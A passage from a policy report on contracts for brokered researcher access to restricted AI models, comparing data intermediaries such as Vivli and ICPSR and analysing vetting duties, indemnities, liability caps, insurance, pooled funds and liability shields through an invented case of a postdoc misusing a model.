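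A *guarantor* answers for researchers' breaches even if it did nothing wrong. The developer only has to prove that the postdoc broke the terms and that the breach caused the loss. But if the postdoc follows the protocol exactly and the model still causes damage, there may be no breach for the guarantor to answer for. Longpre and colleagues propose holding intermediaries responsible for misuse of their API keys and do not mention fault, so the intermediaries would probably be guarantors.

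### Vivli

Vivli is a Massachusetts non-profit that gives researchers access to clinical trial data held by companies and universities. It brokers data rather than models, but it uses the same chain of two contracts. The data contributor signs with Vivli, and Vivli signs a data use agreement with the researcher's institution. Vivli says the second contract is non-negotiable because it came out of long negotiations with the contributors. The contributors therefore helped shape terms that the researcher's institution can only accept or refuse.

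Vivli's own staff have little say over which projects go ahead. According to Vivli's *Data Request Process Overview*, an administrator checks that the form is complete, the contributor checks whether it can supply the data, and a panel or another approving body then judges the proposal's merits. The details vary by contributor. At Pfizer, for example, an independent panel makes the final decision if the company rejects a proposal on scientific merit (*Data requests*).

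Vivli contracts with and pays the members of its independent review panel. Under Vivli's *IRP Charter* (2025), they review proposals "with due care, skill, and ability", but they act in a personal capacity and according to their own expertise, which includes statistics and ethics. A company harmed by a researcher's dishonesty would therefore find it hard to blame Vivli for a careless scientific review.

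Monitoring is fairly light once the work begins. Researchers using Pfizer's trial data work in a private workspace on Vivli's platform. Neither Pfizer nor any other third party can enter it without the researchers' permission, and technical controls prevent the researchers from downloading the data. Vivli's standard agreement with institutions (Vivli, 2025) gives Vivli no right to inspect the institutions' systems. Researchers must send Vivli each paper at least 30 days before submitting it, and Vivli passes it to the data contributor for comment. Vivli may end the agreement immediately after a breach, but it doesn't have to.

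Vivli also disclaims responsibility in the same agreement, which supplies the data "as is" and requires published papers to state that Vivli is "not in any way responsible for" their contents. Its terms of use exclude liability "in any manner" for its platform and secure research environment (Vivli, 2018).

Vivli's agreement gives an injured contributor a claim against the researcher's institution. It makes each contributor a third-party beneficiary and requires the institution to indemnify both Vivli and the contributor against losses from the institution's breaches. The contributor can therefore enforce the researcher's promises without Vivli having to guarantee them. Judging by these terms, Vivli is close to a conduit, although its separate contracts with contributors could impose further duties.

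Vivli can operate without this protection. Its agreement for data contributed by universities, Vivli (2025), contains neither an indemnity nor a third-party beneficiary clause. The companies probably asked for both.

Clinical Study Data Request, another platform for trial data, makes the intermediary responsible for even less. According to *Review of Requests*, an independent panel approves or declines the proposal, and the company then sends the researcher its own agreement. This is close to accreditation followed by a direct contract.

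### ICPSR

ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, takes on more responsibility. Its *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022) describes two main contracts. The first is with the organisation depositing sensitive data, which can accept ICPSR's standard terms or negotiate a formal agreement with Michigan. The formal agreement obliges ICPSR to "monitor and enforce" the duties that researchers accept. The researcher and the researcher's institution then sign the second contract with ICPSR. ICPSR staff approve the project, generally two to four weeks after receiving a complete application.

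ICPSR can also see much of what it has promised to monitor. Researchers using its virtual data enclave work remotely on its servers, and staff review every result before it leaves the enclave. For the most sensitive data, researchers travel to Ann Arbor and use a computer with no network connection, and staff check even their handwritten notes. ICPSR is therefore a gatekeeper for organisations that sign the formal agreement.

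As a broker, ICPSR does not promise to pay for researchers' breaches. Its *Restricted Data Use Agreement for Restricted Data in the Virtual Data Enclave* covers data from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign aid agency. The agreement makes the researcher's institution liable for "all actions or omissions" of its research team and lets the agency sue the institution directly. ICPSR gives no warranties, and its *Terms of Use* say it bears "no responsibility for use of the data".

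However, under ICPSR's terms, the institution does not have to indemnify Michigan for a loss "to the extent and in proportion" that Michigan's negligence caused it. ICPSR's general agreement for data that researchers download, the *Restricted Data Use Agreement* (2018), has the same exception. Vivli's exception covers only gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct.

Suppose an outsider wins $40 million from an intermediary after a researcher breaks the rules, and a court puts 25 per cent of the blame on the intermediary's careless vetting. Under ICPSR's wording, the intermediary would bear $10 million and the university would owe it the other $30 million. Under Vivli's, the university would owe the full $40 million unless the carelessness was gross. ICPSR's wording is better for a broker of model access because it gives the broker a financial reason to vet carefully.

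### The Meta Content Library

ICPSR now has a smaller role in access to the Meta Content Library, an archive of public content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It originally vetted every application and reviewed the results that researchers wanted to export from its enclave, as ICPSR explained when the library opened to more researchers. In December 2025, Meta moved applications to its own website and gave the independent review to CASD, a French secure data centre (Meta, 2025).

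ICPSR's Social Media Archive, SOMAR, still hosts some of the research. Each team analysing data through the library's programming interface chooses between SOMAR's enclave and a secure environment run by Meta (SOMAR, 2026). On its enclave access page, SOMAR states that it neither manages nor reviews applications to the library. It requires each enclave user to accept its security rules, watch a training video of about seven minutes and take a short quiz.

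The contract for using the library is between Meta and the researcher. It lets Meta authorise the research "in its sole discretion" and end access at any time for any reason, and it requires the researcher to indemnify Meta (Meta, 2025). So although CASD's review is independent, Meta has the final say. The contract also allows for separate agreements with the researcher's institution and with third parties involved in access.

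If a researcher misused data in the enclave, ICPSR could fairly say it had not admitted that person. It would have a weaker defence if the enclave itself had failed. Before December 2025, it would have had to defend its vetting as well.

A model broker could divide the work in the same way, with one organisation vetting researchers and another hosting them. The contracts would then have to require each to warn the other. Otherwise the host might dismiss an odd login as a mistake, not knowing that the vetting body had just heard about a previous ban.

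### What reasonable care involves

A gatekeeper's promise of reasonable care needs detail, and ICPSR's checks on applicants are a starting point. To use most data in SOMAR's enclave, a lead researcher must have a doctorate or another terminal degree, according to SOMAR's application guide. The researcher must also provide an institutional email address, a profile on an approved type of website (not LinkedIn), a CV, and up to three examples of responsible work with sensitive data. Everyone else who will handle the data must apply separately.

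These checks deal mainly with identity and competence. In ICPSR's enclave agreement, the institution also declares that no law, regulation or policy bars it from receiving sensitive information, but there is no such declaration about the researcher. A model broker should ask for both declarations. An internet search might find NIH's ban on Bryan Pesta, because a published court opinion describes it. Other bans are private, and the broker may learn of them only by asking the applicant, the university and previous data holders.

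What counts as reasonable monitoring depends on what the broker can see. A broker that hosts the research can examine session records. A broker that only arranges accounts on the developer's servers may see nothing unless the developer sends it alerts, so it should not promise to "monitor" without saying which records it will receive. For the invented case, the clause might say:

> The Broker shall take reasonable care to check each Researcher's identity, competence and history of access to restricted material, including any suspension or ban. It shall review the session records it holds at least once a week. It shall suspend an account within one hour of learning facts that reasonably suggest Misuse.

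This clause makes the broker a gatekeeper for vetting but holds it to fixed standards for the other two tasks. If it takes three hours to suspend an account, it is in breach however hard its staff tried. That is fair because the broker controls its staff and account system but cannot be certain about an applicant's character. The word "reasonably" matters because approved attack research can look like misuse, and the broker should check the protocol before suspending anyone.

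The broker should also keep a dated record of each check. The developer was not there when the broker vetted the postdoc, so it may be unable to prove that nobody phoned the referees. The contract could presume that any check without a record did not happen, unless the broker proves otherwise.

### The argument for strict responsibility

Some developers will want the broker to guarantee the researchers' conduct. The argument is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that this is the broker because it chooses the researchers.

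The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) through the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party bears the loss, it has reason to buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody has to argue in court about which precautions were reasonable.

However, several parties may each be able to prevent part of the harm. Suppose the developer could spend $50,000 a year on a filter that reduces the annual chance of a $40 million loss by one percentage point, preventing an average of $400,000 of loss a year. The broker could spend $150,000 on longer interviews that reduce the chance by a quarter of a point, preventing only $100,000. Only the filter is worth buying. But if the broker bore the whole loss and could pay it, the developer would save nothing by buying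 the filter. The broker could offer to pay for the filter, but the developer would have to agree to install it and keep it running.

Existing intermediaries only partly fit the premise that the broker chooses the researchers. ICPSR's staff approve projects, but Vivli relies on contributors and panels, and Meta keeps the final decision. The university has also chosen the researcher, and has usually worked with that person for much longer than the broker has. A developer that insists on a veto over applicants cannot easily claim that the broker alone chose them.

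Even a broker with complete control over admissions cannot predict what a researcher will want a year later. Vetting is also imprecise when misuse is rare. Suppose two of 1,000 applicants will eventually misuse the model, and the broker's checks flag one of them and 3 per cent of everyone else. The broker would have to refuse about 30 honest people to keep out one wrongdoer, and would still admit the other.

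Choosing the researchers is also only one way to prevent harm. When the postdoc sends queries to the developer's servers, the developer may see every query while the broker sees none. The developer can then stop an attack the day it starts, whereas the broker could only have prevented it months earlier, when it vetted the postdoc. If the broker hosts the research and keeps the logs, it can see more than the developer. In an encrypted enclave, perhaps neither can see enough. The argument for strict responsibility is therefore much stronger when a broker hosts the research than when it only vets people.

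Strict responsibility would also change whom the broker admits. SOMAR charges a new user of its enclave $1,000 plus $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year. Suppose a model broker charged the same and each researcher had a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of causing a $40 million loss. If the broker guaranteed that loss and was able to pay it, its average cost would be $8,000 per researcher per year, which exceeds the fee even before computers and staff. The broker could charge more, which would exclude poorer universities, or admit only researchers from famous ones, who may be no more careful.

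Supporters of strict responsibility have a good reply. A broker with nothing at stake, such as a conduit, has little reason to vet applicants well. It may lose a fee and start an argument by refusing an applicant, but somebody else bears the $40 million loss if it admits a dangerous one.

The broker has some reason to be careful because it could lose the developer's business. Developers can change brokers, as Meta did when it replaced ICPSR as its reviewer, although Meta thanked the ICPSR team and did not criticise its work. But a developer could also drop a broker for admitting the developer's critics, so this pressure does not always encourage better vetting.

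Making the broker liable for carelessness gives it a financial reason to vet applicants properly, without making it pay for intentions it could not have discovered. This works less well for precautions that a court can't check. A file may show that somebody read the postdoc's proposal, but not how attentively, and only a broker that is liable even when it was careful has a financial reason to care about the difference. That is a real advantage of strict liability, but for vetting it is probably too small to justify pushing the broker towards famous universities.

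### The invented case with and without a mistake

Suppose the broker checked everything properly. It confirmed the postdoc's identity and job, spoke to two referees, asked about previous bans and searched for any. It hosted the research and reviewed the session records every week. Eight months into the project, the postdoc needed money, photographed confidential documents on the screen and sold the photos. ICPSR forbids enclave users to photograph the screen, but its software cannot stop them from doing so with a phone.

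A conduit would owe the developer nothing, and neither would a gatekeeper, because a competent broker would not have done more. A guarantor would owe the full $40 million as soon as the developer proved the sale, but the hypothetical broker has only $13 million. The broker would then try to recover the money from the university. A third-party beneficiary clause like Vivli's would let the developer claim directly from the university without bankrupting the broker.

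Now suppose **the broker overlooked a previous ban**. A health data archive had barred the postdoc for two years for lending a login to a friend. The postdoc left the application form's question about bans blank, and nobody at the broker noticed.

A broker acting as a conduit would still owe nothing if it forwarded the form unchanged, since the developer had received the same blank answer. A gatekeeper would struggle to justify not asking the postdoc to complete the form, because any competent broker would have done so.

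The developer would still have to prove that the mistake caused its loss. This would be easy if the broker's rules excluded anyone with a ban in the past five years and the archive would have confirmed the ban when asked. If the rules left the decision to the broker's judgement, the developer would have to show that the broker would probably have refused the postdoc. Courts usually treat this as all or nothing, so the developer could recover the full $40 million if refusal was 60 per cent likely, but nothing if it was 40 per cent likely.

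The reason for the ban therefore matters. If the archive had barred the postdoc for filing an annual report late, most brokers would have issued a warning and approved the project. Lending a login is more serious because it shows the postdoc already ignored a rule protecting restricted material. The broker would reply that doing a friend a favour is much less serious than selling secrets.

The broker might also blame the developer. Suppose the developer received an alert that the postdoc had opened 300 files unrelated to the project, and ignored it for three weeks. Courts do not always reduce damages for breach of contract when the claimant was careless too, so the agreement should specify whether they must. The parties could adapt ICPSR's "in proportion" wording for this purpose. If a court then divided the blame equally between the broker and the developer, the broker would owe $20 million.

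The overlooked ban would not change what a guarantor owed the developer, which would be $40 million either way. But it could affect how much the guarantor recovered from the university. Under an indemnity with ICPSR's wording, the university could reduce its payment by the broker's share of the fault. Under Vivli's wording, the university would have to show that the broker was grossly negligent in missing a blank answer on a form.

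## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

When a broker guarantees its researchers' conduct, the contract usually expresses the guarantee as an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events. The value of an indemnity depends on its wording and on whether the party that gave it can pay. For example, a broker could owe the developer $40 million but have only $13 million to pay it.

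### What an indemnity adds

Suppose one of the postdoc's experiments damages the hospital's network, and the hospital wins $40 million from the developer. To recover the money from the broker as damages for breach, the developer must prove that the broker broke their contract and that the loss was a foreseeable result. An indemnity can remove the need to prove a breach. If the broker promised to cover "any claim arising from the research", it owes the money even if everyone followed the protocol.

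An indemnity commonly covers legal fees too. This is valuable in the United States, where the winner of a lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers. Without that coverage, a developer that spends $2 million defeating the hospital's claim may be unable to recover the money.

A *disclaimer* removes a claim. For example, an institution that accepts Vivli's data "as is" generally can't bring a claim later over faulty records. A *liability cap* leaves the claim in place but limits the total one party can owe another. Neither clause reduces what the hospital can win in court.

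Indemnities in data use agreements typically cover claims by outsiders, according to *What do Indemnification Clauses mean in Data Use Agreements* (2022), a guide from NAACCR, an association of North American cancer registries. If the $40 million is the value of the developer's stolen secrets, no outsider has claimed anything, so an indemnity of this kind doesn't cover the loss. The developer has to sue for damages, subject to any cap. Other indemnities cover the parties' own losses as well as outsiders' claims, so the contract needs to specify which losses are covered. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, includes a model contract for companies that buy AI services, with separate clauses for the parties' liability to each other and their liability to outsiders. A brokered agreement should probably do the same.

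### One-way, mutual and fault-based indemnities

In a *one-way* indemnity, only one side promises to pay. NAACCR's guide reprints an example from its 2010 agreement with researchers. The researcher covers any loss, including lawyers' fees, from claims that arise because the researcher or their associates broke the terms. NAACCR makes no matching promise in the clause.

In a *mutual* indemnity, each side makes the same kind of promise, but the burden can still be uneven. If the university and the developer each cover claims caused by their own staff, the university may well pay more often, because its postdoc runs dangerous experiments.

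A party that gives a *fault-based* indemnity pays only to the extent that it was to blame. ICPSR's exception for the University of Michigan's own negligence works similarly. The drawback is that someone must decide who was to blame, which the parties may dispute for years.

The party that pays for a claim generally wants to control the legal defence, because otherwise someone else decides how its money is spent. Under NAACCR's 2010 clause, the researcher pays for lawyers chosen by NAACCR, which is also the "sole judge" of whether a settlement is acceptable. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the paying party choose the lawyers and negotiate, but the other party may reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation.

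If the hospital offered to settle for $15 million and a public statement that the postdoc's methods were reckless, a broker facing a $40 million bill would be tempted to accept. The postdoc, whose career would suffer, might have no veto under wording like Anthropic's, which gives that right to the indemnified party. A brokered agreement should require researchers' consent to any statement about their own conduct. The parties should also check their insurance first, because liability policies often let the insurer control the defence and refuse to pay for settlements it has not approved.

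### Developers' commercial terms

A developer's lawyers would probably start from the terms they already use with paying customers. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) found that, as of October 2023, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI all supplied their services "as is" and excluded liability for most types of damages. Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required business customers to cover the company against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed the rules.

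Anthropic's terms are now narrower and include an indemnity for customers. The table compares them with OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced, and the version that the US General Services Administration approved for federal buyers on 30 April 2026. All three are direct contracts with customers, not research agreements.

| | Developer covers | Customer covers | Cap | Main exceptions to the cap |
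|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard | Intellectual property claims over paid, permitted use | Claims over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks the usage policy and some other terms | Fees for the past 12 months | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, standard (May 2025) | Intellectual property claims over the service | Claims over the customer's content or applications, or over use that breaks the agreement | Payments for the past 12 months | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees |
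| OpenAI, federal (April 2026) | The same | Nothing | The same | The same, plus fraud and any death or injury that OpenAI's negligence causes |

The developers cover only intellectual property claims, so none of these agreements would indemnify a university that the hospital had sued. Researchers may not get even that cover. Anthropic's indemnity applies to paid use, and a broker might well arrange free access. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude alpha, preview, early-access and beta services from any indemnity, and researchers would often use an unreleased model in one of those forms. OpenAI's indemnity for the model's outputs also does not apply if the customer disabled or did not use relevant safety features. A postdoc studying a model without refusals would arguably fall within that exception, even though the developer had agreed to the study.

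The customer's own indemnity is more worrying because approved attack research can breach an ordinary usage policy. Anthropic's terms could then make the university cover a third party's claim related to that research, without any cap. A drafter who copies this indemnity should first replace the ordinary usage policy with the approved protocol.

The caps also produce odd results. If the university had paid Anthropic $60,000 over the past year and the postdoc carelessly leaked Anthropic's secrets, the university would owe at most $60,000, and nothing for lost profits. If access had been free, the limit would arguably be zero. Yet the university's indemnity for third-party claims would still be unlimited. These terms may suit a company with thousands of ordinary customers, but a developer is unlikely to lend a restricted model if it can recover no more than a year's fees for leaked secrets.

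OpenAI's agreements bar claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap total liability at 12 months' payments. A breach of confidentiality is exempt from the bar but not from the cap, so after a careless leak OpenAI could claim lost profits, but only up to the cap. The cap would not apply if the leak amounted to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Each of the usual exceptions to a liability cap is reasonable, but together they can leave few claims under the cap. Drafters often compromise with a *super-cap*, a second, higher limit for the most serious breaches. In the invented case, the university might owe up to $1 million for ordinary breaches and up to $20 million for leaks and outsiders' claims, with no limit for its own deliberate wrongdoing. The contract should then specify whether a postdoc's sale of secrets counts as the university's wrongdoing, because if it does, one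 dishonest employee can expose the university to unlimited liability.

### Templates without an indemnity

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American research institutions and federal agencies that tries to reduce paperwork, publishes a much simpler template for sending data between institutions. Under FDP (2024), the recipient "assumes all liability" for damages from its use, storage, disclosure or disposal of the data, except where the law prohibits this. Neither side indemnifies the other, and the provider is liable to the recipient only for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

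The express exclusion should prevent a court from reading "assumes all liability" as an indemnity. If a patient sues the provider over the recipient's leak, the provider would therefore have to pay its own lawyers and then seek a contribution from the recipient under the general law. NIH's data use agreement for genetic data also has no indemnities, so universities are used to this arrangement. A developer has more reason to object, because its model could cause far larger losses than a typical research dataset.

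The Antideficiency Act generally stops federal agencies from promising open-ended payments that Congress has not funded, so they have a legal reason to avoid indemnities. The US Department of Commerce's *Indemnification Clause* (2023) is therefore much weaker than its title suggests. The government agrees to consider claims promptly and to pay whatever federal law requires, through the Federal Tort Claims Act or similar statutes, but injured third parties already have those rights without the clause.

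NIST belongs to that department. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) reports that NIST renamed its AI safety consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026 and invited more organisations to join at no cost. A university that joins should check the terms on claims in its research agreement with NIST, and should not expect an open-ended promise to pay them.

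OpenAI's federal agreement shows that a developer will give up the customer's indemnity when the customer cannot sign one. The clause in which the customer would indemnify OpenAI contains only the word "Reserved". The agreement also preserves the Justice Department's right to defend claims against the United States, whereas OpenAI's standard terms give the party paying the indemnity sole control of the defense. A small college might not get the same concession, because the federal government is an unusually attractive customer.

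### Why many public universities refuse

American public universities often face similar restrictions under state law. *Sovereign immunity* means that nobody can sue a government without its consent. NAACCR calls it the most common reason for exceptions to indemnities in data use agreements with cancer registries, because the agencies that run the registries are often not allowed to agree to indemnify anyone.

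A state university that signs an unlimited indemnity may be trying to waive an immunity that only the legislature can waive. Some state constitutions also prevent public bodies from taking on unfunded debts or lending the state's credit to a private company, and an open-ended indemnity could be treated as either. If the official who signed it had no authority to do so, the indemnity may be void, and the developer may not find out until after an accident.

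When state law limits a university's power to indemnify, lawyers often add the phrase "to the extent permitted by law". This lets the university sign, but the law may permit no indemnity at all. A developer should ask which law limits the promise and by how much. It would probably get more protection from a narrower promise, in which the university accepts responsibility for its own negligence up to the amount state law allows and provides evidence of its insurance.

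Private universities can usually give indemnities but may not want to. An indemnity without a cap exposes the whole endowment to losses caused by one research team. UIDP's *Indemnification Warranties and Liabilities* (2021), a presentation by a partnership of universities and companies, describes indemnification as a common way for a legally responsible party to shift a loss to someone else. A university can fairly object if that party is a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

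### Whether indemnities cause the delays

In a study published in *Science* in January 2020, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine at Stanford University, and colleagues examined why data use agreements take so long to sign. They interviewed officials at nearly all of the 50 largest American research universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020).

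The 59 officials in the sample identified slow replies from academics and administrators' own workload as the two biggest barriers (Research Professional News, *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than 'overlawyering'*). Legal liability was among the legitimate concerns in negotiations, but officials spent much of their time repeating arguments about fairly standard terms. Mello and colleagues suggested a universal template and more staff for the offices that negotiate agreements.

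The officials were describing delays in their own offices, and academics might have blamed the lawyers more. The study was also about data, and a university lawyer would reasonably spend longer on an indemnity for a model that can hack into hospital computer systems. But the study suggests that a broker could save a lot of time just by answering emails quickly and using the same contract every time.

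Ellul and Buntic (2026), in *ACCoRD*, presented early results from a more recent British survey of people who work on research data contracts. Respondents named liability and indemnities, along with intellectual property and publication rights, as the terms most consistently hard to agree. Many thought that existing provisions were often sufficient and that standard, consistent wording mattered more than new clauses. These findings rank liability higher than Mello's do, but they don't contradict them, because the hardest clause to agree may still cause less delay than unanswered emails.

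An indemnity can also bring more people into the negotiation. Under Stanford University guidance, data agreements with insurance or indemnification terms go to a central contracting office, which may then consult the university's legal, risk, privacy, information security and export control offices. If a broker had forty host institutions that all worked this way, an indemnity in its template could lead to a review at each one. Omitting the indemnity would avoid some of this work, but the developer would bear losses it might otherwise have shifted.

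### The $40 million loss divided in two ways

Suppose the hospital has recovered its $40 million from the developer, which now seeks reimbursement. The broker promised the developer an uncapped indemnity regardless of fault, but the broker's contract with the university caps the university's liability at $1 million.

The broker owes the full $40 million. It collects $1 million from the university and $10 million from its own insurer, and adds its $3 million of reserves. The developer receives $14 million, and the remaining $26 million is unpaid. The broker is insolvent, so the other host institutions lose their access too. The university has $19 million of insurance that nobody can claim under these contracts.

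Now suppose the contracts make each party pay in proportion to its fault. A court or arbitrator finds the developer 50 per cent to blame, the university 40 per cent and the broker 10 per cent, so they owe $20 million, $16 million and $4 million respectively. The university's $20 million of insurance and the broker's $10 million are enough to cover their shares.

| Who finally pays | Uncapped indemnity from the broker | Shares of fault |
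|---|---|---|
| Developer | $26 million | $20 million |
| University and its insurer | $1 million | $16 million |
| Broker and its insurer | $13 million | $4 million |

The developer is $6 million better off accepting half the blame than it was with a promise of full repayment, though this depends partly on the percentages. If the university can pay only its $20 million of insurance, the developer does worse under the fault-based rule when it is more than 65 per cent to blame, or when the university is almost blameless. But a developer that was 65 per cent to blame has a weak case for demanding full repayment.

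The university has good reason to prefer the capped arrangement, which costs it only $1 million. It would agree to the fault-based rule only if its insurance covered the research and state law allowed it to accept the liability. For the invented case, the clause might say:

> As between the Parties, each Party shall bear any Outsider's Claim in proportion to its fault, up to its limit in Schedule 3. The Developer shall pay the reasonable defence costs until the shares are decided, after which the other Parties shall repay their shares of those costs.

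The phrase "as between the Parties" is needed because the hospital can still sue whomever the law allows. It makes sense for the developer to pay first, since only it can afford to wait for repayment. The limits in Schedule 3 should match the insurance that the university and the broker actually hold. The developer then bears any loss above those limits, much as it did under the broker's worthless promise, but it knows this before the research begins and can buy its own insurance.

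### The judgment-proof problem

A party is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) explains that such a party has too little reason to prevent harms that would cost more than it owns, because it can lose no more than that. The party also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of each premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

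Suppose better monitoring would cost the broker $250,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $40 million loss by one percentage point. It would prevent an average of $400,000 in losses a year, so it is worth buying. But the broker and its insurer together can lose only $13 million, so monitoring saves them an average of $130,000 a year. Unless the insurer lowers its premium, only $30,000 of that goes to the broker, which would be financially better off without the monitoring even though it had promised to cover the whole loss.

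The developer would bear $26 million of the loss under the uncapped indemnity, so monitoring would save it an average of $260,000 a year. It would gain slightly even by paying the $250,000 for monitoring itself. Developers should therefore consider funding a broker's precautions directly, which may protect them better than a stronger indemnity.

Requiring the broker to hold more insurance can also help, because an insurer that might have to pay $40 million has reason to inspect the monitoring and charge more if it is poor. But this works only if the insurer can tell good monitoring from bad. A high minimum level of cover could also exclude small brokers, leaving the work to a large organisation that may have closer ties to developers.

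The developer may also be unable to pay. A large company can probably absorb a $40 million loss, but if its model helped someone cause tens of billions of dollars of damage, it might not be able to compensate everyone.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The invented broker and university have $30 million of insurance between them, but that is only the most their policies could pay. A *general liability* policy mainly covers injury and physical damage to property. *Professional liability* insurance covers mistakes in professional services, such as careless vetting. *Cyber* insurance covers specified losses from data breaches and attacks on computers. An accident in model research could fall outside all three. For example, standard American general liability policies do not treat electronic data as property, so a hospital's erased records may not count as property damage.

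Many policies also exclude *liability assumed under contract*, meaning liability that exists only because the policyholder promised to accept it. This is a serious problem for a broker that gives a no-fault indemnity. If the broker vetted and monitored the postdoc properly, it would have to pay for the hospital's loss only because it had promised to. General liability policies often restore cover for some such promises, but usually only for injury and property damage. If the broker's insurer refused to pay, the unpaid amount in the first calculation would rise from $26 million to $36 million.

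Insurers generally do not pay for harm that the policyholder caused deliberately. The university may still be covered if the postdoc attacks the hospital for ransom, because the university did not intend the attack, but policy wording varies. Cyber policies may also exclude state-sponsored attacks, and Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some of these from standalone cyber policies since 2023. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights through a university's network, the loss might therefore be uninsured.

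Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover an accident, but the insurer could add an exclusion at the next renewal, partway through a two-year research project.

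Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability insurance with Lloyd's insurers in 2025. These products suit a business whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers, since an insurer can test how often that happens. Insurers will find it much harder to price the risk that a postdoc will get attack code from a model without refusals and then lose control of the code. They have few past claims to learn from, and one misconfigured environment can affect several organisations at once, as the 2026 cyber evaluations showed.

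Policy limits also need checking, because a $20 million limit often applies to all claims in a year combined. If the university has already used $5 million on an unrelated accident, the remaining $15 million will not cover its $16 million share in the second calculation. Many professional and cyber policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a broker that cancels its insurance when the project ends may have no coverage when the hospital sues a year later.

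A certificate showing "$10 million of cyber insurance" gives little information about what the policy covers. The agreement should require each insurer to confirm in writing that its policy covers the approved research, including tests with safeguards removed. It should also require notice if an insurer cancels its policy or adds an AI exclusion, and let the broker suspend the project until replacement cover is in place.

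### Pooled funds and government backstops

A *pooled fund* would spread large losses among several organisations, as the Price-Anderson Act does for American nuclear power. Under the Act, each plant operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. Operators do not have to set the whole amount aside in advance.

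Four developers using the same broker could make a similar promise on a much smaller scale. If each agreed to contribute up to $6.5 million after an accident, together they would cover the $26 million that the broker could not pay. The pool would pay the hospital regardless of which developer's model had caused the damage, but each developer's share should depend on the risk its model poses. A company offering only black-box access to a public model should pay less than one offering an unreleased model that can attack computer networks. Pooling would also give each developer less reason to be careful, as it would for universities that shared the cost of untraceable leaks, so the members would need a right to inspect one another's precautions.

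A *government backstop* covers losses that private insurers cannot or will not bear. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, the government pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The programme pays only if the industry's total insured losses exceed $200 million, so an equivalent programme for AI would help with a rare catastrophe that could bankrupt a developer, but not with a $40 million accident.

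*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a stronger version, in which developers would have to buy indemnity from the government for fees based on experts' estimates of the risk each developer poses. In principle, this reduces the judgment-proof problem because a developer would pay for dangerous choices before any accident. The fee would be hard to set because experts disagree greatly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and if it were too low, taxpayers would subsidise the risk. Covering a university's share of a routine research accident does not justify building such a system, but brokered research could benefit if one already existed.

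### Dean Ball's liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies and accept a yearly audit. In return, the law would shield it from tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) when other people misused its models.

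The developer would lose its protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The government could also revoke a private body's licence, which would end the protection for every company the body had certified. Ball suggested that protection might weaken or end above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, including harm from a model that escaped from internal testing.

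Ball compares AI to other general technologies, such as the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball argues that suing a developer over a customer's misuse is similarly misguided. Standards with regular audits might also prevent more harm than the distant threat of a lawsuit. The comparison is weakest for brokered access, because developers would give selected customers models with safeguards removed, and phone companies do nothing similar.

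In the hypothetical case, the shield would probably apply if the postdoc attacked the hospital for ransom. It is less clear whether it would apply if the postdoc carelessly left a connection open and the model reached the hospital's network, because the postdoc would not have deliberately misused the model and the developer would not have been using it. A statute would need to specify whether outside research counts as use by the developer or by somebody else.

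The shield would also make the university and the broker more important targets for claims. Suppose the second calculation concerned deliberate misuse, and the shield removed the developer's 50 per cent share. Under joint and several liability, the hospital could still seek the full $40 million from the university and the broker. If they divided it in proportion to their fault, the university would owe $32 million and the broker $8 million. The broker's insurance could cover its share, but the university's would fall $12 million short. If each owed only its original share, the hospital would be unable to recover $20 million.

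Ball's proposal was not designed for brokered research, so the objection is to applying it there unchanged. The certification body could require developers to pay for insurance that covers host institutions and brokers, at least when researchers use models without their normal safeguards. The developer would keep its liability shield, and the hospital would have a better chance of being paid.

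## Penalties for breach

Indemnities and insurance determine who pays for a loss, but do less to stop a postdoc from causing one. A postdoc who sells the developer's secrets for $50,000 cannot repay a $40 million loss, and a $1 million claim deters someone with few savings about as much as a $40 million one. A brokered agreement therefore needs penalties that matter to a person without much money.

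### Four kinds of penalty

*Money owed under the contract* includes ordinary damages and any sum the contract fixes in advance. *Loss of access* can range from a week's suspension to a permanent ban. *Professional consequences* include dismissal, a finding of research misconduct and exclusion from grants. A criminal court can also impose *fines or imprisonment under a statute*.

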